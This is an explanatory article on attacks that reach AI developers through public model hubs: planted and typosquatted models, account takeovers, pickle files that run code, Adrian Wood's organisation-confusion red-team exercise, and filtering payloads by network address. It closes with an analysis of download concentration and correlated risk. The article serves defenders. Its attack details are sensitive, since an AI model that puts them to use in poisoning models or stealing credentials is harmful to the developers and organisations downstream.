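# Watering-hole and dependency-poisoning attacks through public AI model hubs

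## What watering-hole attacks and model hubs are

A watering-hole attack is a cyberattack that reaches victims through a place they already visit. In the strict sense, the attacker first breaks into that place, usually a website, and alters it to infect visitors. For AI developers, one such place is the model hub, a public site where anyone can publish or download machine-learning models. The best known is Hugging Face. Most AI developers download a large model from a hub and build on it instead of training their own, so an attacker who controls what they download can run a payload (the part of an attack that does the harm, such as stealing passwords) inside many organisations without contacting any of them.

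A planted model is a malicious model that an attacker publishes and leaves for developers to find. In a trusted-source takeover, the attacker compromises something developers already rely on, such as a well-known model, a software package, a publisher's account or the hub itself. Strictly, only the takeover is a watering-hole attack, because planting a model doesn't involve breaking into anything. The looser sense of the term covers both, and the harm to a developer who downloads the malicious files is much the same.

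### The origin of the name

The term "watering-hole attack" dates from a July 2012 blog post by the security company RSA, *Lions at the Watering Hole* (Gragido, 2012), which compared attackers to a lion lying in wait where its prey comes to drink. The post described a campaign that RSA had named VOHO. The attackers had broken into several legitimate websites, probably with stolen passwords for uploading files, and added JavaScript that sent each visitor's browser to a second site. That site checked whether the visitor was running Windows and Internet Explorer, then used a flaw in Java to install gh0st RAT, a remote-control program that can switch on a computer's webcam and microphone.

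The attackers chose the websites because of who read them. RSA said only that the sites mostly served Massachusetts and Washington, DC, but Krebs on Security (2012), a security news site, identified several of them from cached server logs. They included the websites of the Carter Center, the National Democratic Institute, Radio Free Europe, a Massachusetts bank and a county government in Maryland. The site that delivered the malware belonged to curling enthusiasts in Toronto.

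In its fuller report, quoted by Krebs on Security, RSA counted 32,160 machines redirected by the hacked sites, of which 3,934 (12%) downloaded the attack files. RSA took each download as a sign of a successful infection, which is reasonable, but a download doesn't prove infection. The number of organisations is less certain because RSA's first post gave more than 4,000 and the later report gave 731.

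Infosecurity Magazine's *The VOHO campaign* credits RSA with coining the phrase "watering hole", though the technique was already familiar. MITRE's *Drive-by Compromise*, an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attackers' methods, gives "strategic web compromise" as another name for it and cites a May 2012 article with that phrase in its title. MITRE treats the watering hole as a special case of the drive-by compromise, in which a website attacks the browser of anyone who loads the page. In a watering-hole attack, the attacker picks a site visited by a particular community, such as people in one industry or region. *Watering Hole*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also uses the term in its strict sense, in which attackers compromise legitimate websites to infect their visitors.

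### The 2013 attack on mobile developers

Within a year, attackers used the same method against software developers. In January 2013 Facebook's security team discovered an intrusion and traced it to a handful of employees who had visited a compromised website for mobile developers. The site had put malware on their laptops. Facebook (2013) reported in February that the laptops were fully patched and had up-to-date antivirus software. These defenses failed because the attackers used a Java flaw that was not yet publicly known (a "zero-day"). Facebook said it had no evidence that the attackers had reached its users' data.

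The website was iPhone Dev SDK, a forum where iPhone app developers exchanged advice. Apple disclosed a breach a few days after Facebook, and The Next Web's *How an iOS developer site led to hacking of Apple and Facebook* (2013) connected it to the same forum. In a statement included in BuzzFeed News' *The Innocent-Looking Site That Helped Hack Apple And Facebook*, an administrator said that the attackers seemed to have hijacked a single administrator account and used it to insert JavaScript into the site's pages by editing its visual theme. The attackers apparently stopped of their own accord on January 30. The administrator learned of the attack from a news article about three weeks later.

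The Security Ledger, a security news site, reported from sources close to the investigation that the same attackers had also set up watering holes on at least two other sites for mobile developers, one of them for Android, and on sites unrelated to software. Victims included Twitter, Microsoft, carmakers, US government agencies and a candy company. The attackers had one trojan for Macs and another for Windows. They also seem to have selected which visitors to infect, since the forum's owner, Ian Sefferman, visited the site and never received the exploit, while other visitors did. This makes an attack hard to spot, because the people who run the site can load their own pages and see nothing wrong.

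Nobody published a full count of victims. A timeline by the security company F-Secure includes a Reuters report of "hundreds of companies", but that figure came from one unnamed person. Facebook's security chief, Joe Sullivan, told The Security Ledger that nobody had the whole picture and the public might never get it.

It is hard to say what the Facebook employees should have done differently, because reading a developer forum was part of their job and their machines were well maintained. The weak point was one administrator's account at a small site outside the company. The attackers still needed a rare flaw in Java to run code on the machines of people who viewed the page. An attacker using a model hub may not need a flaw, because some model formats run code when a program opens them.

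### Supply-chain attacks and poisoned dependencies

Attacks through model hubs also belong to a second family, software supply-chain attacks. *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines these as attacks in which someone gets into a software vendor's network and corrupts the product before the vendor sends it to customers. The standard example is the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a company that sells IT-management software. Intruders reached the server on which SolarWinds built its Orion product and inserted a backdoor, which the company's routine updates carried to its customers. The intruders then picked out the few victims they cared about.

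That definition applies to software from a vendor with a network to break into, but a lot of software has no such vendor. Programmers assemble programs largely from free components, or dependencies, which their tools fetch automatically from public registries such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). CISA therefore lists the compromise of open-source code as a separate technique. Dependency poisoning means inserting malicious content into a component that other people's systems fetch and use. A component that many organisations rely on is a shared dependency, and a single compromise of it reaches all of them at once. CISA considers most supply-chain attacks to require considerable skill and long commitment, but it counts tampering with open-source code among the simpler kinds that ordinary criminals sometimes carry out.

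In a simple example from CISA, researchers in 2018 found twelve malicious libraries on PyPI with names like "diango" and "djago". One attacker had uploaded them to catch people looking for django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The fakes contained all of django's real code, so a developer who tested one would have found that it worked like django. But they could also restart themselves whenever the computer booted and give the attacker remote control of it.

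This is typosquatting: registering a name that resembles a known one and waiting for someone to mistype it or misread it. A related trick, dependency confusion, puts a public package in the place of a private one with the same name. SLSA (2024), a project that sets standards for proving where and how software was built, explains the usual sequence:

1. A company keeps its internal packages in a private registry, and sets its build tools to look there first and in the public registry second.
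2. An attacker learns the name of an internal package, from the company's open-source code or its shipped products, or just by guessing.
3. The attacker registers that name in the public registry and uploads a malicious package under it.
4. Sooner or later someone at the company runs a build with the wrong settings. The tool goes to the public registry and installs the attacker's package.

Some tools make the last step easier. When one discouraged setting is turned on, Python's installer compares the private and public copies of a package and installs the one with the higher version number, so the attacker only has to give the public copy a large version number.

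Unlike dependency confusion, which targets a particular organisation, typosquatting catches anyone who gets a package name wrong. Even so, according to SLSA, typosquatting can do more lasting damage. Because the imitated package is public, the attacker can distribute a perfect copy, wait for people to build it into their products, and add the payload months later as an update. SLSA also mentions a newer variant, in which an attacker can register a package name that language models make up when they write code, then wait for someone to follow the model's suggestion.

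Both tricks work because many package managers identify a package by its name and nothing else. Developers ask for models by name too.

### One model download, step by step

Suppose a developer needs a model that sorts customer emails by topic. The developer searches Hugging Face, compares a few results, perhaps by number of downloads, and opens one. The page shows the model's repository, a folder that holds its weights (the numbers that training produced), configuration, code and description. Hugging Face repositories use Git, a version-control system, so each one keeps a history of changes to its files.

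A model's description on a hub is called its model card. It usually covers the model's purpose, training and weaknesses, and often includes a few lines of code to copy. The publisher writes the card, so a malicious publisher can write a good one or copy someone else's.

Next the developer copies the model's address, for example google-bert/bert-base-uncased. The part before the slash is the namespace, the name of the account or organisation that owns the repository. The part after the slash is a name the owner chose. On Hugging Face, users can manage repositories only in their own namespace or in that of an organisation that has given them write permission, so the namespace is the main evidence of who is responsible for the files. The name after the slash is very weak evidence, because Hugging Face has a button that duplicates a public model into the user's own namespace almost instantly,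 and the copy keeps the original's name unless the user changes it. The copy's history is also squashed into a single entry. People have ordinary reasons to duplicate models, so many repositories can have the same name after the slash.

The developer then pastes the address into a loading call. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, this is one line of code that calls the function from_pretrained with the address in quotation marks. As Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains, the library fetches the configuration, which lists properties such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, and uses it to select the right kind of model. It builds a model of that shape with random weights, then downloads the trained weights to replace the random ones. For a chat model, a second call normally fetches the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model reads, and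 the chat template, a text pattern that turns a conversation into the model's input.

A repository can hold many versions of its files at the same address. Each version is called a revision, and a developer can request one by branch (a named line of development), tag (a label such as v1.0) or commit hash (a long string that identifies one exact version). If the developer doesn't specify a revision, the library downloads the latest version on the main branch, as Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains. The same script can therefore download different files in March than it did in January, even if the developer changes nothing. Requesting a version by its commit hash is called pinning, and the library accepts only the full hash, not the seven-character short form that Git users are used to. The library caches the downloaded files locally in a folder named after the commit hash,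 so a developer who forgot to pin can still look up which version was downloaded.

The weights themselves come in a handful of formats:

- Pickle is Python's format for saving objects, long the usual one for PyTorch weights, and it can run code when a program opens the file.
- Safetensors stores only numbers and descriptive data and runs no code when read; Transformers loads it in preference to pickle when the repository has it.
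- GGUF packs a language model into a single file for running on one's own machine.

Usually, the code that builds the model is part of Transformers, which the developer has already installed, and the hub supplies only data. When Transformers does not include a model's design, the publisher puts the missing Python files in the repository, and the library runs this remote code only if the developer adds trust_remote_code=True to the call. Hugging Face scans every repository for malware but still tells users to take extra care with such models and recommends loading them at a specific commit hash in case the code has changed. If the developer allows remote code without specifying a hash, the library runs whatever code is on the main branch at the time of the download.

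## How attacking a hub differs from attacking one victim

An attacker who wants to get into a particular company often starts with spear-phishing. The attacker picks an employee, learns enough about them to write a believable message, and tries to get them to open a file or hand over a password. An attacker using a hub waits for developers to download something malicious, without having to write to any of them.

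### Cost, choice and timing

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper on the economics of online crime, divides attacks into scalable ones, which take barely more effort as the number of targets grows, and targeted ones, which take effort for each person. Scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people. To compensate, a targeted attacker has to choose people worth much more than average, which means knowing in advance who they are. According to the paper, most careless internet users aren't worth that individual effort, which helps explain why so many of them come to no harm.

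Spear-phishing targets particular people, although it probably takes less effort than it used to. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, now lists spear-phishing by language model as a technique. But the attacker still has to find the right people, and every extra message is another that somebody might report. Uploading a model to a hub takes the same effort whether ten developers load it or ten thousand. Taking over an existing model or package takes more work at the start, because the attacker usually has to get into somebody's account, but reaching more victims after that takes no extra work.

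An attacker who plants a model on a public hub gives up control over who the victims are and when they arrive. A spear-phisher chooses the person and the day, and can try a colleague if the first message fails. Someone who plants a model has to wait for a developer to download it, which could happen the same afternoon or a year later, at a company the attacker has never heard of.

An attack through a model hub doesn't send the victim a message, so much of the usual protection against phishing doesn't apply. Mail filters have nothing to inspect, and employees who have learned to distrust unexpected attachments don't receive any. A developer who searched for a model and picked it from a list of results is also likely to trust it more than a file from a stranger.

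A malicious model on a public hub is also more exposed to discovery than a spear-phishing message, which may reach only one inbox. The hub's scanners, security companies and curious strangers can all inspect it, and if any of them detects a problem, the hub can remove the model for everyone.

### The odds across many developers

An attacker who wants to reach one company through a hub can get in through any of its developers who pulls the malicious model. Suppose the company has 200 developers, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of pulling it over a year. The chance that all 200 avoid it is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one pulls it is about 63%.

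If each developer at a company independently had a 0.5% chance of pulling a poisoned model, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10% with 20 developers and over 99% with 1,000. The 0.5% is an invented figure, and a developer who pulls the model becomes a victim only if the payload runs. Still, the company can't ignore this risk, even if each developer reasonably could.

The independence assumption fails when developers don't choose for themselves, which must be common. They copy a line of code from a colleague, follow the same tutorial, or load whatever the team put in its shared setup. In the extreme case, one person picks the model for all 200. The chance of a bad pull then falls to 0.5%, but if it happens, everyone gets the bad model. If instead there are ten teams of 20, each sharing one choice, the chance of at least one bad pull is about 5%, and each bad pull reaches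 20 people. The expected number of affected developers is one in all these cases. Sharing a choice makes bad pulls rarer, but each one affects more people, and the average harm falls only if someone checks the shared choice properly.

Developers' risks also rise and fall together. In Dark Reading's *ML Model Repositories* (2024), Mary Walker, a security engineer at Dropbox, points out that the trending models on Hugging Face often include a suddenly popular one from an unknown user. If that model is malicious, every developer's risk goes up in the same week, then drops almost to zero once somebody reports the model and the hub takes it down.

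### Planted models, takeovers and storage

An attacker needs only an ordinary account to upload a malicious model. The main task is getting developers to choose it. One way is to give it a familiar name, as with the fake OpenAI repository that appeared on Hugging Face in May 2026.

In a trusted-source takeover, the attacker doesn't have to persuade developers, because they already use the model or package. In March 2026, North Korean attackers took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package with more than 100 million downloads a week, and published versions that installed a backdoor. The bad versions were on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, for no more than three hours. But *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that Google's security teams helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries.

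The attackers got into the axios account by using social engineering on its maintainer. A takeover can therefore begin with targeted deception, as spear-phishing does, but the attacker has to fool only one maintainer instead of somebody at every victim company. The source of an attack can also be the hub itself, as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face showed.

Some attackers use a hub merely to store malware for victims they have lured somewhere else. In the TrustBastion campaign, those victims were Android phone users, who may never have heard of Hugging Face. Bitdefender's *Android Trojan Campaign Uses Hugging Face Hosting for RAT Payload Delivery* describes the attack in steps:

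1. The victim, probably after seeing an advertisement warning of an infected phone, installs a free security app called TrustBastion. The app has no obviously dangerous functions.
2. The app immediately demands an update, in a window that resembles those of Google Play and Android.
3. The app contacts the attackers' website, which returns a link to a file in a Hugging Face dataset.
4. The phone downloads that file, which is the real malware. Once the victim grants it the permissions it asks for, it can record the screen and show fake login pages for payment services such as Alipay.

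The attackers used Hugging Face because security software often flags traffic from little-known domains and is less likely to flag traffic from an established one. They uploaded a slightly different build about every 15 minutes to evade tools that recognise malware by a file's exact fingerprint. After 29 days the repository had more than 6,000 commits. It disappeared at the end of December 2025, and the operation soon moved to another repository, with the same code under a different app name.

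Hugging Face removed the datasets quickly after Bitdefender contacted the company. FutureFive's *Hugging Face used to spread Android trojan TrustBastion* (2026) covered the findings on January 30. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* put the number of victims in the thousands, but Bitdefender's report gives no count.

TrustBastion posed little direct threat to teams that download models, since a developer had no reason to fetch an Android app from an obscure dataset. However, thousands of phone trojans can inflate a count of malicious files on a hub without making its models any more dangerous. TrustBastion is also a reason for companies not to treat all traffic to Hugging Face as harmless just because their developers use the site.

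### Whether a planted model is a watering hole

By the strict definition, planting a malicious model on a hub isn't a watering-hole attack, since it involves no break-in. There is some case for calling it one, though. MITRE's *Drive-by Compromise*, an entry in its general ATT&CK catalogue, lists ways to attack a website's visitors, including posting malicious content through the site's own features, such as forum posts and comments. Like uploading a model, that requires no break-in.

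But a malicious forum post attacks the browser of anyone who opens the page, while a malicious model can't harm a developer until they download and load it. The ATT&CK entry on preparing such websites, Drive-by Target in MITRE's *Stage Capabilities* (2021), also describes a watering hole as a website that the attacker has compromised. Since both entries are about websites and browsers, even the takeover of a popular model fits better under ATT&CK's supply-chain compromise.

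The label has a practical consequence. A defender who looks up watering holes in ATT&CK will find advice about browser sandboxes, script blockers and keeping browsers up to date, none of which stops a malicious model from running code when a developer loads it. These entries are more useful:

| Case | Closest ATT&CK entries | Closest ATLAS entries |
|---|---|---|
| Planted model | Upload Malware (T1608.001); Malicious Library (T1204.005) | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0115.001); AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) |
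| Trusted-source takeover | Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools (T1195.001) | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) |
| Hub used as storage | Upload Malware (T1608.001) | Stage Capabilities (AML.T0079) |

The ATT&CK column is approximate because none of those entries mentions model hubs. Upload Malware, in MITRE's *Stage Capabilities* (2021), covers both backdoored files that victims find by chance in a public repository and malware that an attacker only stores on a web service, so it includes both a planted model and TrustBastion. Malicious Library, in MITRE's *User Execution* (2025), distinguishes between backdooring an existing popular library and creating a new one. The entry on software dependencies, in MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise*, is mainly about tampering with components that people already use, but it also covers typosquatting, so a planted model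 with a deceptive name could also fit there.

ATLAS fits better because its entry on staging mentions Hugging Face and it has separate entries for publishing a poisoned model and for a victim's systems taking it in. MITRE marks both as "realized", its label for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. MITRE added the current publishing entry in July 2026, so older documents may instead cite *Publish Poisoned Models* (AML.T0058).

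### Adrian Wood and organisation confusion

In 2023 the security engineer Adrian Wood, who blogs as 5stars217, tried to get into many kinds of companies through Hugging Face. He did this as a red-teamer (someone who tests defenses by attacking them) and for bug bounties, which companies pay people for finding weaknesses in their systems. He presented the results that year at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

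Hugging Face let anyone create an organisation under any unclaimed name, whatever their email address. Wood registered the names of well-known companies that had no page there, expecting only to make his malicious models look more respectable. Engineers from company after company then found the pages and asked to join. Wood let them in, and some of them created repositories, public or private. As the administrator, he could read and change whatever they uploaded.

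Wood calls this organisation confusion. It suits an attacker because infecting a model that people already use is much easier than persuading them to use a new one. In a follow-up post, *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (5stars217, 2024), he rated it the most effective way he had found to reach people with malicious models. He added that the owner of a fake organisation can invite employees instead of waiting for them to join, and that the invitation arrives in an official-looking email from Hugging Face.

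Hugging Face marks some organisations as verified, which requires an email address at the matching domain. Wood noticed no difference in how people behaved when the mark was missing. Protect AI, which sells security tools for machine learning, reported in *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* that it had found several other repositories under names imitating well-known organisations. It also pointed out that developers who download a model by code never see the mark.

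Organisation confusion does not fit neatly into either planting or takeover. The attacker plants the organisation without breaking into anything, but the models inside it can be real ones that the victims trust because their own colleagues made them.

Wood's models worked normally and gave believable results. When one ran, hidden code contacted his server, which checked the request's network address. If the address belonged to a target company, the server sent a remote-control program suited to the machine. Otherwise, it withheld the program. Wood did this to avoid infecting strangers and to make the program harder for security researchers to obtain.

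One company detected an early version. Its investigator suggested that the activity might be expected in machine-learning training and asked the team to confirm, and the matter went no further. The program was Sliver, a publicly available remote-control tool. Wood believes an ordinary malware scan of the file would have identified it.

Wood's account leaves out the numbers needed to calculate a success rate. He mentions several bounties, but not how many names he registered, how many people asked to join or how many machines he reached. It is also unclear whether he altered the employees' models. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a copy of MITRE's case study of the exercise, describes him adding malware to a target model and uploading it again, whereas Dark Reading reports only that he could have. His most surprising finding, that people joined a fake page for their own employer without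 anyone asking them to, doesn't depend on any of these details.

### Aiming a broad lure at one target

The address check in Wood's experiment lets an attacker show everybody a lure but attack only one company. Attackers were doing this long before model hubs existed. MITRE describes a group that put code into websites to screen visitors' addresses and attack only those of interest, and also cites a group that used watering holes against a specific range of addresses.

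Attackers can also sort victims after infection. About 18,000 customers downloaded the infected SolarWinds update, according to *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022), and the intruders pursued only a few of them. In early 2026, attackers used infected installers of DAEMON Tools, a Windows program, in a similar way. According to Vanderlee and Carrera, the attackers first collected information from a broad set of infected machines, then sent more powerful malware only to selected targets, including government and scientific bodies in Belarus and Thailand.

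Filtering removes much of the targeted attacker's disadvantage. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* argues that criminals who attack internet users need either scalable attacks or an efficient way to find worthwhile targets in a large population. A malicious model with a filter can provide both. It spreads at no cost per victim, and the attacker can identify the valuable victims after they have loaded it.

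For the same reason, a harmless test run is weak evidence that a model is safe. A developer who tests a suspicious model outside the company's network may see nothing unusual because the attacker's server doesn't send the final program to outside addresses. The filter can also miss real targets, since an employee working from home or on a rented cloud machine may not appear to belong to the company. The filter hides only the final program. The code that fetches it is still in the model file for anyone to examine, and when Wood extracted that code from his own model, he found the signs of an attack obvious.

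### Why machine-learning environments attract attackers

Few companies train models only on public data, so the machine that loads a downloaded model often has access to private data too. A malicious program that reads a lot of this data may look like an ordinary training job. The investigator who dismissed Wood's program mistook it for a training job.

Credentials also attract attackers. Wood advises looking for them in environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) and in notebooks (documents that combine data scientists' code with its results). These often contain keys to databases and other services. He also found in-house tools for connecting engineers to stores of data and models, which already had the necessary permissions. Many of the machines were temporary and had few security controls, and programs on them often ran with full administrator rights. A stolen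 key usually keeps working after the machine is deleted, until somebody revokes it.

In 2023 Wood also said that the lack of defensive tools helped attackers. The products that companies used to screen software packages did much less to screen models, and the engineers he interviewed had little time to research a model before trying it.

Criminals have since targeted AI software as a way into other systems. Between February and May 2026, a group known as TeamPCP poisoned packages on PyPI, npm and other registries, mostly to steal credentials. Vanderlee and Carrera report that the group tried to move from compromised AI software into victims' wider networks.

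### What wide reach costs the attacker

The more people download something malicious, the sooner one of them is likely to notice. Vanderlee and Carrera call open-source compromises "noisy" because the security community often finds and publicises them much faster than it does attacks on a vendor's own software.

Early discovery hurts attackers more when victims arrive slowly. Three hours was enough for the axios attackers. People usually download the package about 1.8 million times in that period, though many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions. A planted model starts with no users and has to stay up long enough to attract some, so early discovery can ruin the attack. Wood also expected serious attackers to prefer takeovers, because they were the most obvious way to succeed. In 5stars217's 2024 post, he guessed that many of the malicious models then on Hugging Face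 belonged to bounty hunters and red-teamers, and that real criminals would instead go after existing users and replace their models.

Most of the people who load a malicious model may also be useless to the attacker. A spy interested in one defense contractor gains nothing from infecting a student's laptop and risks getting caught. This may be why compromises of commercial software in 2025 and early 2026 differed so much from those of open-source packages. Vanderlee and Carrera found only a handful of commercial compromises, mostly espionage operations that deliberately hit few targets. In the most significant case, North Korean attackers got into a developer's machine at a cryptocurrency firm and altered the firm's software to steal about $1.4 billion from a single customer.

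A thief can be less selective about victims. TeamPCP sold what it stole or worked with ransomware and extortion groups, so it didn't need its own use for every company it got into. Being unimportant is therefore little protection for a team that downloads models. A small company might never be worth a spear-phisher's time, but its cloud keys are still worth stealing when collecting them takes no extra work.

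## Measuring how many developers depend on the same models

A team that uses one public model can share several dependencies with other organisations. For example, a company's support chatbot might run on a version of Qwen, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, that someone else has fine-tuned (trained further on new examples). The company then depends on the hub that delivers the files, the publisher whose account controls the repository, the base model that Alibaba trained, and the library that loads the model. Each of these dependencies is shared with a different set of organisations, so each needs its own count.

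### The hub

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2.56 million on February 3. The hub also holds a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces (small web apps that often demonstrate a model), according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on Hugging Face's autumn figures.

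Nobody seems to have a good estimate of Hugging Face's share of all model downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that some traffic goes through other sites, such as ModelScope. For an individual team, the share is often close to 100%, because the usual loading call goes to Hugging Face unless somebody changes the settings.

People also worry about that dependence for reasons other than security. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* describes bloggers urging people to save their favourite models in case the site closes. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied that it wasn't going anywhere. The prediction looks far-fetched, but a team should probably know whether it could work for a week without the hub.

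### Popular models and their publishers

According to Hugging Face's summer 2026 figures, as reported by theCUBE Research, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

Downloads are concentrated in a very small share of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks and found that they accounted for 49.6% of downloads. These came to 2,875 different models, or about 0.15% of the hub at the time. In March, Hugging Face (2026) gave the same 49.6% for only the top 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats this claim. It is probably a mistake, as the Hugging Face report's four authors all co-wrote the earlier paper, which gives that percentage for 14 times as many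 models.

If an attacker takes over a publisher's account, the publisher's share of downloads matters more than a single model's, because the account controls every repository in its namespace. Longpre and colleagues ranked models and publishers by downloads for models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The most popular model, DeepSeek-R1, had 2.8% of downloads, and the top ten models together had 13%. The most popular publisher had 16.4%, and the top ten publishers had 53%.

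That top publisher, lmstudio-community, is a repackager, meaning it converts other people's models into formats that run well on ordinary computers, often by quantizing them (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). It and two similar accounts, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of downloads. Someone who gets a DeepSeek model from a repackager has to trust the repackager's account as well as DeepSeek. Models from unaffiliated individuals accounted for another 34% of downloads, and a person working alone is unlikely to have a security team.

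### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. If four publishers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of downloads, the index is:

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

The index runs from almost zero, when thousands of publishers have tiny shares, to 1, when one publisher has all the downloads. Some economists calculate it with percentages instead of fractions, which turns 0.30 into 3,000. On the 0-to-1 scale, the index is the chance that two randomly chosen downloads come from the same publisher, which is roughly what a defender wants to know about shared dependencies.

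The squared shares of the ten largest publishers in Longpre and colleagues' ranking add up to 0.046. No other publisher had more than 2.2%, so the rest can add only about 0.01. The index is therefore around 0.05, the same as for 20 publishers of equal size. It used to be much higher. Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. Hobbyists and small groups then took much of their share as image generators became popular. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, mainly because of DeepSeek and Qwen.

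One account with 16% of downloads is a very good target, so a security team might worry about an index of 0.05 even though a competition regulator wouldn't.

The result also depends on who is credited with a repackaged or fine-tuned model. In some of their analyses, Longpre and colleagues credit the developer of the base model instead of the account that published the file. A defender needs both versions of the result, because the publisher can replace the file with a malicious one and the base model's developer determined most of what is in the weights.

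### Base models and their descendants

Hugging Face records a model's parentage in base_model tags, which the model's publisher supplies. A tag names the parent and can also give the relationship, such as fine-tune or quantized copy. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these tags to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the hub. One tree starts from a Granite language model by IBM and contains 147 models across five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the 18 have children of their own, and most of the tree descends from those two.

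Qwen has far more derivatives. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026. By August there were 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, according to Constellation Research, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported more than 170,000 for the autumn. Lambert and Brand tracked new derivatives of about 1,500 prominent language models, excluding repackaged copies, and found that Qwen's share of them rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

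An attacker who altered one Qwen repository wouldn't get 170,000 infected models, though. Qwen is a family of many separate models, with 66 in the Qwen3 series alone. What happens to a descendant also depends on how its publisher made it:

- A full fine-tune or quantized copy has its own weights. If the publisher made it before the attack, it stays clean. If the publisher made it afterwards, it may inherit a weight backdoor (behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger) and keep it even after someone repairs the original.
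- An adapter is a small file of changes to a base model. The library has to load the base model as well, often straight from the original repository, so a change there can reach the adapter's users without anyone touching the adapter.

Malicious code hidden in a pickle file doesn't normally carry over to a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning writes the weights to a new file. But the person doing the fine-tuning had to open the original, so their machine may already be infected.

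### The loading library

Transformers was the most common library in the model descriptions that Laufer and colleagues collected. Developers who use other libraries may still depend on much of the same code. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined 817 GitHub projects that refer to models listed as unsafe and assigned 332 of them to Transformers. But projects built on Keras, TensorFlow, Ultralytics and several other frameworks often ended up calling the same few download functions, such as hf_hub_download, from Hugging Face's own client library.

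A flaw or malicious update in a library can harm people even if the models they use are safe. When attackers compromised Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO image-recognition models, they put cryptocurrency-mining malware into the parts of the package that download and load models, so choosing a different YOLO model wouldn't have protected users.

### Why download counts mislead

All these shares are based on counts of downloads, not users. Lambert and Brand define a download as any request to the service that hosts the model's files, whether from a person or a program.

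Automated requests increase download counts. Many software projects run their tests after every change, and the tests may fetch a small model each time. For example, vLLM, a program for serving language models, downloads Meta's OPT-125M for its tests, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) adds that some researchers may use the hub to store versions of their own work, in which case some of a model's downloads come from its author.

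Caching lowers download counts. A company can download a model once, keep it on an internal server and run it on thousands of machines, but the hub counts only one download. Cloud services that keep their own copies have the same effect on a larger scale.

Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal records and tried to correct for the automated requests. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For many of their results, including the publisher shares above, they also ignored downloads made more than a year after a model was created, because old software keeps fetching old models.

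This is sensible for measuring popularity but less so for measuring exposure to attack. An attacker can steal passwords from a test server that loads a poisoned model, even if nobody looks at the model's output. An old model that thousands of forgotten scripts still download would be a good target for a takeover, but the one-year filter removes it from the ranking.

Counts of models with at least 200 downloads conflict. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 in 2025. If the hub had roughly three million models by summer 2026, the figures from that summer imply about 430,000. A model's lifetime downloads can't fall, so unless people deleted a huge number of popular models, the two sources must define a download differently.

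Likes are not a good substitute for downloads, since theCUBE Research reports that only one model was in both the top 25 by downloads in 2026 and the top 25 by likes. Wang and colleagues counted how many Spaces list each model. Only 2.24% of models appeared in any Space, and the most used tenth of those accounted for 79.8% of the links between Spaces and models. These links correlated only moderately with downloads, so automated requests alone are unlikely to explain the concentration. But there is no public figure for the number of separate organisations that load a model, which defenders would most like to know.

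### Correlated risk

Suppose 1,000 organisations each face an independent 1% chance of compromise over a year. On average, about ten are compromised, and about 96% of the time the number is between 4 and 16.

Now suppose all 1,000 depend on one component, which has a 1% chance of compromise, and that a compromise hits everyone who depends on it. The average is still ten, as it is when developers share one choice of model, but there is a 99% chance that nobody is hit and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are.

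Most real cases are somewhere in between, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index shows where. Say each organisation relies on one component, and each component independently has a probability *p* of compromise. A component with a share *s* of the *N* organisations hits either *Ns* of them or none, so the variance of the number it hits is *N*²*s*²*p*(1 − *p*). Adding this up over all the components gives *N*²*p*(1 − *p*) times the sum of the squared shares, which is the index *H*. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the number hit typically strays from its average, is the square root of that:

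*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *H*)

With 1,000 organisations and a 1% chance of compromise for each component, the results are:

| How the organisations share components | Index | Average number hit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has its own | 0.001 | 10 | 3 |
| Shares like those of Hugging Face's publishers | 0.05 | 10 | 22 |
| Four components with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% | 0.30 | 10 | 54 |
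| All share one | 1 | 10 | 99 |

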